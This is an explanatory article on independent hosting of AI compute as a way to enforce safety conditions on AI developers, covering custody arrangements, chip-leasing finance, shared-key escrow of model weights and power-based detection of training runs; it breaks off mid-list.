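# Independent hosting of AI compute as a way to enforce safety conditions

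## What a compute host is and what enforcement requires

Independent hosting of AI compute is a proposed arrangement in which a body that no AI developer controls holds data centres, rents their capacity to several developers, and requires them to meet safety conditions to keep using it. The proposal builds on the fact that some of the companies that train the most capable AI models do not own most of the machines they use, so whoever holds those machines can, in principle, switch them off.

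"Compute" here means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the power, networking and buildings that support them. A developer is a company that trains models. A host, or compute provider, holds compute and makes it available to developers. A safety condition is a requirement a developer must meet to keep using the compute.

### Why developers rent, and from whom

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusting the numbers that make up the model, known as its weights. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. A training run takes far more compute than any one answer, but the answers add up. Sastry, Heim and colleagues judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that inference already took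 most of the world's AI compute. They also noted that a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands. A large training run is therefore hard to move, but a finished model is easy to move because anyone who copies its weights can run it elsewhere.

Developers rent mainly because building is expensive. The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw, and the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, in *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, puts the cost of one gigawatt of capacity at roughly $30–50 billion. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts, about three times what it had a year earlier, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Building that much would cost $57–95 billion at Hargreaves Lansdown's estimate. OpenAI spent $16 billion on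 rented compute in 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI.

Compute hosts fall into three groups. Hyperscalers are very large general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale. The rest are AI developers with spare capacity, such as SpaceX, which trains the Grok models. SpaceX now makes its AI money mainly by renting data centres to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). The groups overlap. Google sells compute to customers and also trains its own Gemini models, so it competes with the developers that rent from it.

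### The case for acting through compute

Sastry and colleagues gave the first full statement of why anyone who wants to influence AI development should look at compute. An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute, and the first two are information. Once somebody publishes an algorithm, nobody can take it back; the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed. Chips are physical objects, and four properties follow or come with that:

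- People can find them. A large cluster needs power and cooling on an industrial scale.
- People can count them. The number of chips, multiplied by their rated speed and the hours they run, gives a ceiling on the work they can have done.
- Their holder can withhold them. Crudely, whoever has the chip can pull out the network cable or the power lead.
- Few firms supply them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

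Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated, though less so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This makes regulation easier, since a rule has to reach only a few companies. It probably also makes an independent host harder to set up, because only 29% of compute is held by anyone else, including Chinese owners and developers that own their chips.

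Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge limits to this case. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and some narrow models could be dangerous with very little compute. Developers may also learn to spread training over many sites, which would make a run harder to detect. Denying compute therefore works best on large training runs, less well on large-scale inference, and hardly at all on a small operator with a copied set of weights. Whoever can deny compute also has power over who gets to build AI at all, and could abuse it.

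### Hosts as intermediaries

Sastry and colleagues wrote about compute in general, from chip factories to treaties. A month later, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) focused on hosts in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They proposed that hosts stand between regulators and developers, much as banks help enforce money-laundering rules and airlines help enforce security rules. A bank identifies its customers, keeps records, asks about unusual transactions and sometimes refuses one. Heim and colleagues gave hosts four roles like these and judged how far hosts could already fill each one.

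| Role | What the host does | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securer | Helps protect weights, data and algorithms from theft | Adequate against opportunists if the customer does its part; not against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeper | Keeps data on who its customers are and how much compute they use | High; hosts already collect much of it for billing |
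| Verifier | Checks identity, type of work and amount of compute against what the customer has declared | Likely for identity and for large workloads; not possible for finer details unless the host sees the customer's code or data |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access | High for a whole account; not possible for one particular model unless the host sees code or data |

In the paper's most concrete mechanism, the host withholds compute for training runs above a certain size until the developer proves that it has taken a required step, such as notifying the government. The host then doesn't have to look for violations afterwards. The UN Scientific Advisory Board later described an international version, in which developers notify their government or an international body and hosts check the notification before releasing large-scale compute. The board called this technically feasible but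 did not address the politics.

Heim and colleagues described their proposal as a conceptual model. Their worked example was Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They noted that a developer could evade the scheme by moving its work to a country with laxer rules or by splitting it among several hosts so that none sees the whole. Both problems get worse if only one host takes part.

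### Three versions of the idea

People who talk about a host enforcing safety may have quite different institutions in mind.

One kind of host is a private company that rents out compute and writes its own safety conditions into its contracts. Heim and colleagues note that a host could extend its terms of service to cover AI development and enforce them without waiting for a government. This version is the quickest to start but also the weakest, because a developer that dislikes the conditions can sign with another host.

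In another, the host carries out a regulator's rules. Hosts already have some duties of this kind. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* explains that export controls create legal risks for companies that house AI chips for others. Proposals for know-your-customer checks (checks of who a customer is and what it intends to do) would add more duties. A legal duty binds competing hosts alike, so a customer can't avoid it by switching hosts, at least within one jurisdiction. But this requires a law, and the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026 is not one. The accord provides for outside auditors, but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it is voluntary, carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

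In the remaining version, several states set up a facility together because none of them trusts the others' data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a "mutually verified data center" as part of a scheme it considers possible within a few years, given serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists neutral data centres, "jointly built and physically secured by parties", among its options. In both proposals, the facility is mainly for checking claims about AI without exposing secrets, which is a much smaller job than hosting an entire industry's training runs.

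From here on, a "neutral host" means one that does not compete with its customers, is not controlled by any of them, and applies the same conditions to all. A limited search of the web, and of news from mid-September 2026 onwards, found no neutral host that operates with safety conditions, though one could exist unnoticed. The closest was Voltage Park, a cloud company that started in 2023 with $500 million from the Navigation Fund, a philanthropic endowment. According to Sacra's *Voltage Park*, its mission was to widen access to compute, which is a different aim from setting conditions on it. The company completed a merger with Lightning AI, a commercial cloud platform, in January 2026, according to its lawyers at Latham & Watkins (2026).

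### Five steps that must all work

A power to switch machines off is only one part of enforcement. For a safety condition to change what a developer does, five things have to happen:

1. Somebody states the condition precisely enough that a breach is recognisable.
2. Somebody detects the breach.
3. Somebody with the authority to do so decides to act on it.
4. The action actually stops the work.
5. The host can bear the cost of stopping.

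US law sets similar requirements when the government attaches conditions to foreign investments. Such agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, as a former reviewer explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. These criteria leave out the cost to the enforcer, which hardly matters for a government but matters for a compute host, because enforcing a condition could lose the host its biggest customer.

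A host could lease compute on the simple condition that no large training run begins before an outside evaluation. This condition is realistic. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that independent evaluators work inside the leading AI companies with access much like an employee's.

The condition needs a number to define "large." Executive Order 14110 used 10²⁶ operations (single calculations on a chip), a level that no publicly known model had reached when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Any such threshold will become outdated, so the contract needs a way to revise it. The contract also has to name acceptable evaluators, list what they must test, and specify whether the developer must pass the tests or only take part. A developer that only has to take part can start training even after receiving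 an alarming report.

**Detection.** The same order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. If its chips averaged 40% of their rated speed, it would need 29 days. The host therefore has weeks at most to notice, and less on a bigger cluster. It can probably tell that a large training run is under way, but it cannot tell from its own records whether an evaluation took place, so the evaluator has to report to the host directly. If the developer divides the run equally between two hosts, each counts 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, and sees nothing wrong. Which conditions are worth writing depends largely on how much a host can learn without reading its customers' code and data.

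Somebody has to judge whether a developer has broken the conditions, since a developer suspected of training one large model may reply, perhaps correctly, that it is training several small ones. Heim and colleagues advise keeping this decision separate from detection, because the evidence may come from outside the host and the right response may be milder than a cut-off, such as a fine, a reduction in capacity or a report to the authorities. Neutrality matters most at this step. A host is not a convincing judge if it trains its own models, because it gains when a rival's run stops, or if it depends on one tenant's rent, because it gains when that tenant's run continues. The contract also has to give the host the right to suspend service on these grounds.

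A host that controls the machines can easily cut off a customer's account, technically speaking, but some leases leave much of that control with the customer. Custody, meaning practical control of the chips, the weights and the encryption keys, determines what the host can actually shut down. A developer may also have other hosts. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI, and from SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026). If one of them refused a training run, Anthropic could try to move it to another. Spare capacity was scarce in 2026, so a refusal could still delay a developer by weeks or months. That may be long enough to enforce the condition if the required evaluation takes two weeks, but not if the developer never intends to submit to one.

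A host that enforces a safety condition by cutting off a customer loses rent for as long as the machines stand idle, and it may lose the customer for good. One customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Infobae reports. A neocloud with heavy debts and no other line of business would find it even harder to refuse a customer on principle. Large customers know this when they negotiate, as do competing hosts when they set their prices. A legal duty that binds every host would ease the pressure, and so would an owner or funder willing to absorb the loss. The most direct evidence on whether hosts accept such losses comes from cases in which infrastructure companies had grounds to cut off a customer and had to decide whether to do it.

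## Who holds the chips, the model weights and the keys

A host can switch off only what it controls, which varies widely between deals. Some hosts supply a building and electricity but have no login on the machines inside. Others run the developer's model themselves. In all the common arrangements, though, the developer normally keeps its own copy of the model weights, so a host with full control of the machines may still have very little control over the model.

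### From the developer's own site to a model the host runs

A developer that owns both its chips and its site has no host. Only its electricity and network suppliers could stop it from outside, and they have no reason to know what it is training.

In colocation, the developer owns the machines but keeps them in a host's building. The host supplies power, cooling and usually a network connection. It can stop a rack or a whole room by switching off a circuit breaker or unplugging a cable. It has no account on the machines, so it can't stop just one user or one job.

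With a bare-metal lease, the host owns the machines and the developer controls all the software on them. Servers normally contain a small separate computer for remote management. A host that keeps the login to this computer can turn the server off or reinstall its software without physical access. If the developer gets the login instead, the arrangement is closer to colocation.

In a managed cluster, the host also runs the software that assigns jobs to chips, stores files and checks who may log in. It can suspend one account or cut a customer from 50,000 chips to 5,000. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, uses the term "control plane" for the administration interfaces that let an operator shut down, duplicate or reconfigure services.

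In managed inference, the host runs the finished model and sells access to it, as Amazon does through Bedrock and Google through Vertex AI. The host knows which model it is running, so it can withdraw that model without affecting the others, which a host usually can't do in the other arrangements. But managed inference covers only finished models, so it gives the host no way to stop a training run.

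In some newer deals, one company owns the chips and another runs the building. The owner exists only to hold the chips, which it buys with borrowed money and leases to the developer.

The table shows who usually holds each right, though a contract can reassign most of them. The weights column describes machines without confidential computing, a hardware protection that hides data from the machine's operator.

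| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who can cut power or network | Who can revoke access | Who can reach the weights | Who takes over on default or insolvency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer-owned site | Developer | Developer and its utilities | Developer | Developer | Developer's creditors |
| Colocation | Developer | Host and developer | Developer; the host can only bar people from the building | Developer; host by tampering with machines | If the developer fails, its creditors take the chips; if the host fails, its creditors take the building |
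| Bare-metal lease | Host | Host | Host, for whole machines | Developer; host through physical or low-level access | If the developer fails, the host re-lets the chips; if the host fails, its lenders take them |
| Managed cluster | Host | Host | Host, down to one account or job | Developer and the host's administrators | As for a bare-metal lease |
| Managed inference | Host | Host | Host, down to one model | Host and developer | As for a bare-metal lease; the developer keeps its own copy of the weights |
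| Chips leased from a financing vehicle | The vehicle | Whoever runs the building | Developer or site operator; the vehicle only after a default | Developer; site operator by tampering | If the developer fails, the vehicle and its lenders |

### Chip-leasing vehicles and their lenders

In October 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley lined up $63 billion for a vehicle of this kind, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). The vehicle will buy AI chips and networking equipment from the chip maker Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. About $43.5 billion is senior debt, whose holders are repaid first if the chips have to be sold. Blackstone is providing the committed part of the debt that ranks below the senior debt.

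The lenders also have a guarantee from Broadcom. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom pays any shortfall between the chips' sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune report. For example, if Anthropic owes $40 billion, the guaranteed amount is $29 billion. If the chips then sell for $20 billion, Broadcom pays $9 billion and the lenders lose the remaining $11 billion.

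The owner of such chips has few grounds for taking them back. Neither side can cancel Anthropic's Broadcom leases except on a default, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which is based on a confidential draft of Anthropic's share prospectus. A breach of a safety condition would therefore allow the owner to cancel only if the lease listed it as a default. Missing payments is far more dangerous for the tenant, because certain payment or performance defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease obligations due at once, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*.

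Lenders would probably resist adding a safety default. They earn money while the tenant pays, and this tenant would be hard to replace. UA.News reports that Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said the chips in question, Google's TPUs, carry a higher re-leasing risk than Nvidia's because they suit a narrower group of users. But lenders have real power before the chips arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus lists about $213.8 billion of its commitments as subject to termination rights or to conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise financing. A lender that cared about safety could ask for conditions at that stage, when it would lose little by refusing to lend.

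Hosts borrow against chips too. CoreWeave raised $7.5 billion this way in 2024, as Mint's *How Wall Street lenders are betting big on the AI boom* reported, and its large contracts with customers such as Microsoft helped reassure the lenders. If an independent host did the same and then defaulted, its chips could pass to lenders who had never agreed to any safety conditions. The host would need its lenders to promise in advance that whoever takes the chips will keep the conditions in force. Commercial tenants often get a similar promise from their landlord's lender, which agrees to let them stay as long as they pay rent. Lenders might charge the host for such a promise, since fewer customers would rent chips that carry safety conditions.

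Investors use similar vehicles for buildings. The fund manager Blue Owl took 80% of the joint venture that owns Hyperion, Meta's data centre in Louisiana, and the venture raised another $27 billion in bonds, according to Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street*. Meta rents the site and can leave every four years. If it leaves and the site sells for too little, Meta pays the investors the difference. This guarantee protects the investors if the building is left empty, but it doesn't address what Meta trains there.

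The developer owns the model weights, so if it becomes insolvent, whoever winds it up could sell them to a buyer that has not signed the host's conditions. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing also temporarily stops most creditors from seizing property, so a bankrupt developer could keep running leased chips while a court sorts out the claims.

### Why stopping machines does not stop a model

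The largest models have several hundred billion to a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer that in about 27 minutes. A developer that serves its model from several hosts may not need to copy anything, because each host already has the weights.

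A cut-off does more damage to a training run, because training is harder to move, but the developer still loses little work. Developers regularly save checkpoints (copies of the half-trained weights) and can restart from the latest one once they find enough suitable compute.

Preventing a model from running at all would require control of every usable copy of its weights. Ordinary compute rental doesn't give a host that control, so the parties would have to set it up separately.

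### Software escrow as a precedent

Software escrow is probably the closest commercial precedent. A bank that relies on a small supplier's software may worry that the supplier will go bankrupt and leave nobody able to maintain it. The supplier therefore deposits its source code with an escrow agent. All three sign a contract listing the events that entitle the bank to a copy, usually the supplier's insolvency or its failure to maintain the product.

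The agent has little discretion by design. Typically, the customer sends a notice claiming that one of the listed events has happened, and the agent passes it to the supplier. The supplier then has a fixed period, often about ten working days, to object. If the supplier doesn't object, the agent releases the code. If it does, the agent keeps the code until the two sides agree or a court or arbitrator decides. The agent may test whether the deposit is complete, but it doesn't have to decide who is right.

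A trustee for model weights could work from a similar list. It could unlock a model only after a named evaluator confirms that the required evaluation took place. It would not have to judge whether the model is dangerous, which few trustees would be competent to do. Disputes would be more of a problem than in software escrow. A bank can usually keep running its existing software while lawyers argue over the source code, but a new model that stays locked for six months could lose most of its commercial value.

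Escrow also leaves the supplier with its own copy, which is fine for the bank because it only wants a spare. But a developer that kept a readable copy of its weights could still use them if the trustee refused access, so to make a safety condition enforceable, the developer would have to give up direct access to its own model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic contemplate this for models with dangerous capabilities, whose owner may wish to isolate the weights from the start of training so that even the owner can't reach them directly. Their aim is to prevent theft, but enforcing a safety condition would need the same design.

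### A worked example of shared keys

Suppose the developer encrypts a model's weights so that nobody can use them without a secret number, the key. It wants any two of three parties (itself, the host and an independent trustee) to be able to unlock them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. The method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

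A toy version uses only the numbers 0 to 16 and starts again from 0 after 16, much as the hours on a clock start again. Let the key be 11. Choose a random slope, say 4, and give each party one point on the line 11 + 4*x*:

- The developer gets the point at *x* = 1, which is 15.
- The host gets the point at *x* = 2, which is 19 and wraps round to 2.
- The trustee gets the point at *x* = 3, which is 23 and wraps round to 6.

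If the developer and host combine their points, they can see that the line goes from 15 to 2 in one step. This change of −13 wraps round to 4, which is the slope. Going back one step from 15 gives 15 − 4 = 11, the key. The host alone knows only that the line passes through 2 at *x* = 2. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one line through that point, so the host has learned nothing about which key is correct. A real key would typically have 256 bits, but the method is the same.

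This arrangement gives no single party a veto, which weakens it as a safety measure. If the host refuses, the developer and the trustee can still unlock the weights and run them elsewhere, and if the trustee refuses, the developer and the host can proceed without it. The host and the trustee can stop the developer only if both refuse. Together, they could also unlock the weights without the developer's knowledge, which a developer would be unlikely to accept for its most valuable asset.

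Sharing the key works better against hackers. A thief who steals one share learns nothing about the key, and a thief with two shares still needs the encrypted file. If each of the three shares independently has a 5% chance of theft in a given year, the chance that thieves get at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%.

A developer that wants to evade a condition already holds one share, so it needs to bribe only the host or the trustee to get a second. If each has a 5% chance of giving in, the developer succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. The host is probably easier to bribe because it earns rent when the model runs.

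Requiring all three shares would cut these figures to about 0.01% for thieves and 0.25% for the developer. But then any one party could block the model out of spite or by losing its share. A simpler design might give shares only to the developer and the trustee and require both shares, with a sealed backup of each. The host doesn't really need a share, since it can already turn off its own machines. The thieves' chance would then be 0.25% and the developer's 5%, ignoring the backups. The 5% is an invented number, and a flaw in software that all the parties use would expose several shares at once. Even so, the sums show that a scheme designed against theft may be poor at enforcement.

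None of these schemes can stop a copy that is already running. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, a machine needs readable weights to run the model, because computing directly on encrypted weights is not yet practical at this scale. A trustee that changes its mind after unlocking the weights can only block the next start, and only if nobody has saved the key or the readable weights.

Better engineering would narrow this gap. The parties could combine their shares only inside protected hardware, which would release the key only to approved software. They could also design that software to require new approval every 24 hours and to erase the weights if approval is refused. A refusal would then take effect within a day. In an emergency that can't wait that long, the trustee would still need the host to cut the power.

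### The host as a security risk

Giving a host more control also gives its employees, and anyone who breaks into its systems, more opportunities to steal the model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how cloud companies can limit this risk during inference. The hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software it is running. A key-management service checks the attestation and releases the decryption key only to software that the model's owner has authorised. The host's staff can then keep the machine running without being able to read the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer some version of this. Amazon goes further with its Nitro System, which it designed to keep its own operators out entirely. A third party has checked that design.

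Operators who can't read the weights may still have access to the control plane, which lets them shut down a service, duplicate it or change its security settings. A host that enforces safety conditions needs to be able to shut down a customer's service, but not to duplicate it or loosen its security, which are powers a thief would want. An independent host should probably separate these powers, so that one employee can shut down a service but several must approve any change to its security settings.

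The protections also have gaps. The design paper covers inference but not training, when the weights are just as worth stealing. It also doesn't cover the links between the many chips that share one model. An insecure backup would defeat the whole system, and the owner has to trust that nobody has leaked the hardware's signing key.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public safety rulebook, required Anthropic to document how its models would meet its security standard even in a host's environment with different safeguards. Any specific demands on the host itself would go into contracts, which companies rarely publish.

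*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels. The top two should withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends that models needing those levels have confidential computing with protection against physical attack, keys that the protected hardware itself generates and stores, and software audited and signed in advance. These recommendations bind a host only if it agrees to them.

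If an independent host served five leading developers, one successful break-in could expose all five companies' models. A developer considering the host would reasonably ask for security at least as good as a hyperscaler's, which a new organisation might need years to achieve.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is moving towards leased chips in dedicated sites, under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, says the reason is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute but also compete with it, and could put their own needs first. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, and that Anthropic will lease the compute. It puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most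 of its compute goes to R&D* gives $161.2 billion for the Broadcom leases, and neither article explains the difference.

The programme grew out of earlier deals. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in custom-built data centres with Fluidstack in Texas and New York. In August 2026, it set up Theseus Infrastructure with two investors, Macquarie Asset Management and Singapore's GIC. Theseus will develop and operate sites and lease them to Anthropic. According to Macquarie (2026), GIC and funds managed by Macquarie will own Theseus, with Anthropic as the anchor tenant.

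Anthropic will own very little of the infrastructure it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Some of its power deals run for 20 years, while its chip leases run for five. Cape Fear Advisors note that Anthropic secures data centre capacity early and waits to commit to chips until its needs are clearer.

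The operator of such a site could probably cut the power, cooling and perhaps the network, and keep people out of the building. The chips' owner, backed by its lenders, could probably recover the chips after a default. Anthropic leases the chips directly, so it presumably controls the software, user accounts, weights and keys. The public accounts don't settle every point. CNA's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google*, relaying a June report by The Information, said that Anthropic planned to manage its leased data centres itself. If it does so at some sites, the landlord there would have even less control.

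Anthropic's arrangement is closer to colocation than to renting from a cloud company. No hyperscaler runs the control plane, so none can suspend an account or withdraw a single model. The site operator has only a crude physical switch and knows little about what the machines are doing. It also has a strong reason not to use the switch, because it constructed the building for one tenant. Theseus is therefore not a neutral judge, although its owners don't train rival models.

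Anthropic's reasons for the programme could count both for and against accepting an independent host. It objects to suppliers with competing interests, which a neutral host would not have. But it also warns investors that its business could suffer if third parties curtail, reprice or terminate its compute, according to CNA, and a host with safety conditions would be asking for the right to curtail or terminate it. Direct will not replace the clouds soon. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion up to 2036 and Google at least $114.5 billion up to 2033, Tom's Hardware reports. Copies of its models are therefore likely to run for years both on machines that hyperscalers manage and in buildings whose operators control little beyond the power supply.

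## What a host can observe about its customers' work

A host that supplies only a building and electricity can learn something about what the machines are doing from its electricity meter. A host that also runs the machines can find out much more. But neither would normally know which model a customer is training or whether anybody has tested it, so a host can check conditions on how much computing a customer does much more easily than conditions on what the customer computes.

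### What a host's records contain

Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers of various sizes between October 2023 and February 2024. Hosts already collected most of the data needed to estimate a customer's compute use, mainly because they needed it for billing and maintenance. The table summarises the data hosts have when they own the machines.

| Information | Does the host have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
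| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer's name, payment details and login locations | Yes | Much of it, unless the host checks carefully |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
| Power draw, and network traffic inside and out of the cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Only by changing the work itself, which probably slows it down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some hosts do | By changing the work, or by faking the readings if the customer controls the software |
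| Code, training data, model, purpose and evaluation results | No | The host has only the customer's word |

What a host can observe depends on the custody arrangement. In colocation, the host has power and network readings but cannot see individual chips. In managed inference, it knows which model is running but may not know why a customer wants an answer or what the customer does with it.

### Counting operations

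A host can estimate the size of a customer's work with one multiplication:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rating for one chip. Utilisation is the share of that rating the chip achieves on average, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

A cluster of 220,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% utilisation, would perform 220,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. It would pass 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the revoked US executive order, after about 1.14 million seconds, or 13 days.

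The host knows the number of chips and the hours almost exactly, so most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation and peak speed. The cluster would need 17.5 days at 30% utilisation and 10.5 days at 50%. Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Many AI chips are rated about twice as fast for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, so a switch to 8-bit training could cut the 13 days to less than seven. A contract with a compute threshold should specify which rating to use.

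Real clusters of this size also mix chip types. SpaceX's Colossus 1, for example, contains several generations of Nvidia chips. If 30,000 of the 220,000 chips were rated at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the cluster would reach the threshold in about 11 days at the same utilisation. It might take longer in practice, because each step of an ordinary training run finishes only when the slowest chip does.

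Even published estimates can be quite inaccurate. Heim and colleagues wrote that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10²⁶ operations. The formula gives about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations for that many chips, so about 38,000 would be enough.

This total is an upper limit on the size of any single training run. The 13 days of work could be one run of 10²⁶ operations, ten runs a tenth of that size, or no training at all. Network records can lower the limit, since machines that exchange no data can't be training the same model. If the cluster were split into four equal groups with no traffic between them, no run could exceed a quarter of the total.

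### Telling training from inference

When many chips train a model together, they calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Because the chips are synchronized, the whole site's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Power draw during inference is less regular, since requests arrive at random times and the software keeps regrouping them.

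Power engineers already have to plan for the difference in power use between training and inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the power supply free for extra machines, because the chips reached peak power at the same time, while inference left about 21%.

Four studies from 2026 tested how well an observer can use such signals:

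- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings built into Nvidia chips, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips working together.
- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 chip. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.
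- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to record both permitted work and training, but built the detector from the permitted work alone. The detector then flagged anything that looked different.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter on the power supply of a whole facility.

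| Study | Training without disguise | Training with disguise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy over the whole data set, which includes disguised runs | 43–87% on the hardest disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of five-second windows detected | At least 99.9% for five disguises |
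| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | One disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, but at least 87% of such runs were caught within a day |

These are good results, but they come from small experiments and a simulation. Kimpson's test model had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models, and none of the four studies measured a real cluster of thousands of chips. The facility meter detects a regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle would trigger it as well as training.

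False alarms are probably the bigger problem for a host. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, separate monitors on 220,000 chips would raise 25,000 false alarms an hour, so a detector that works well on one chip could be useless if a host simply installed it on every chip. However, one alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and a sensible host would combine the signals from many chips before acting. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that a 5% error rate might be too high if each alarm could lead to a report to a regulator.

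However, disguising training is expensive. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their disguises cut training speed by 28–69%. The disguise that worked best against the simulated facility meter needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result in small-scale training. A developer that already pays billions in rent would notice such an increase in its bill, and its investors might too.

A measurement's reliability also depends on who controls the measuring device. Software on the machine reads the built-in counters, so a customer that controls all the software, as in a bare-metal lease, could report invented numbers or replay old ones. The customer couldn't falsify readings from the host's own power meter this way. In a managed cluster, the host controls the lower layers of software, so it could rely more on the counters.

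A leading developer, though, will usually be training models and will say so. Distinguishing training from inference is more useful when a customer has rented machines only for inference. It could also support a milder penalty than a full cut-off. A host could order a developer to stop training but let it keep serving its existing users, then use the power signal to check that training had stopped.

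*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for governance. Developers can now improve a model's answers by using more compute during inference. Some training methods also have the model generate many answers and learn from the best ones, so part of the training run is inference.

### Confidential computing and the host's view

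Confidential computing, the hardware protection that keeps a host's staff from stealing model weights, also keeps them from checking what the model is. To inspect a customer's code or training data, the host would need the access that this protection blocks. For a leading developer, that access would probably be a worse risk than most of the breaches of the safety conditions it might uncover.

A host can still estimate the size of a customer's work under confidential computing, which doesn't hide the number of chips, the hours or the electricity bill. Confidential computing interferes only when the host wants to know the content of the work, such as which model is running or whether a test took place.

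Measurements from outside can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. Gargiulo and Kulp's own probe took 10 million readings a second, and a developer might reasonably refuse to have one on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues found that two readings a second were enough for the facility meter, and such slow readings of a whole building should reveal much less.

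### Proving one fact without showing the rest

A host may not need to see the customer's work if the customer can prove one specific fact about it. Many modern AI chips and processors have a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area that the machine's operator can't read. Suppose the condition is that a new model must complete an outside evaluator's tests before the developer offers it to the public. The check could work as follows:

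1. The evaluator writes a test program and gives the host its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the program.
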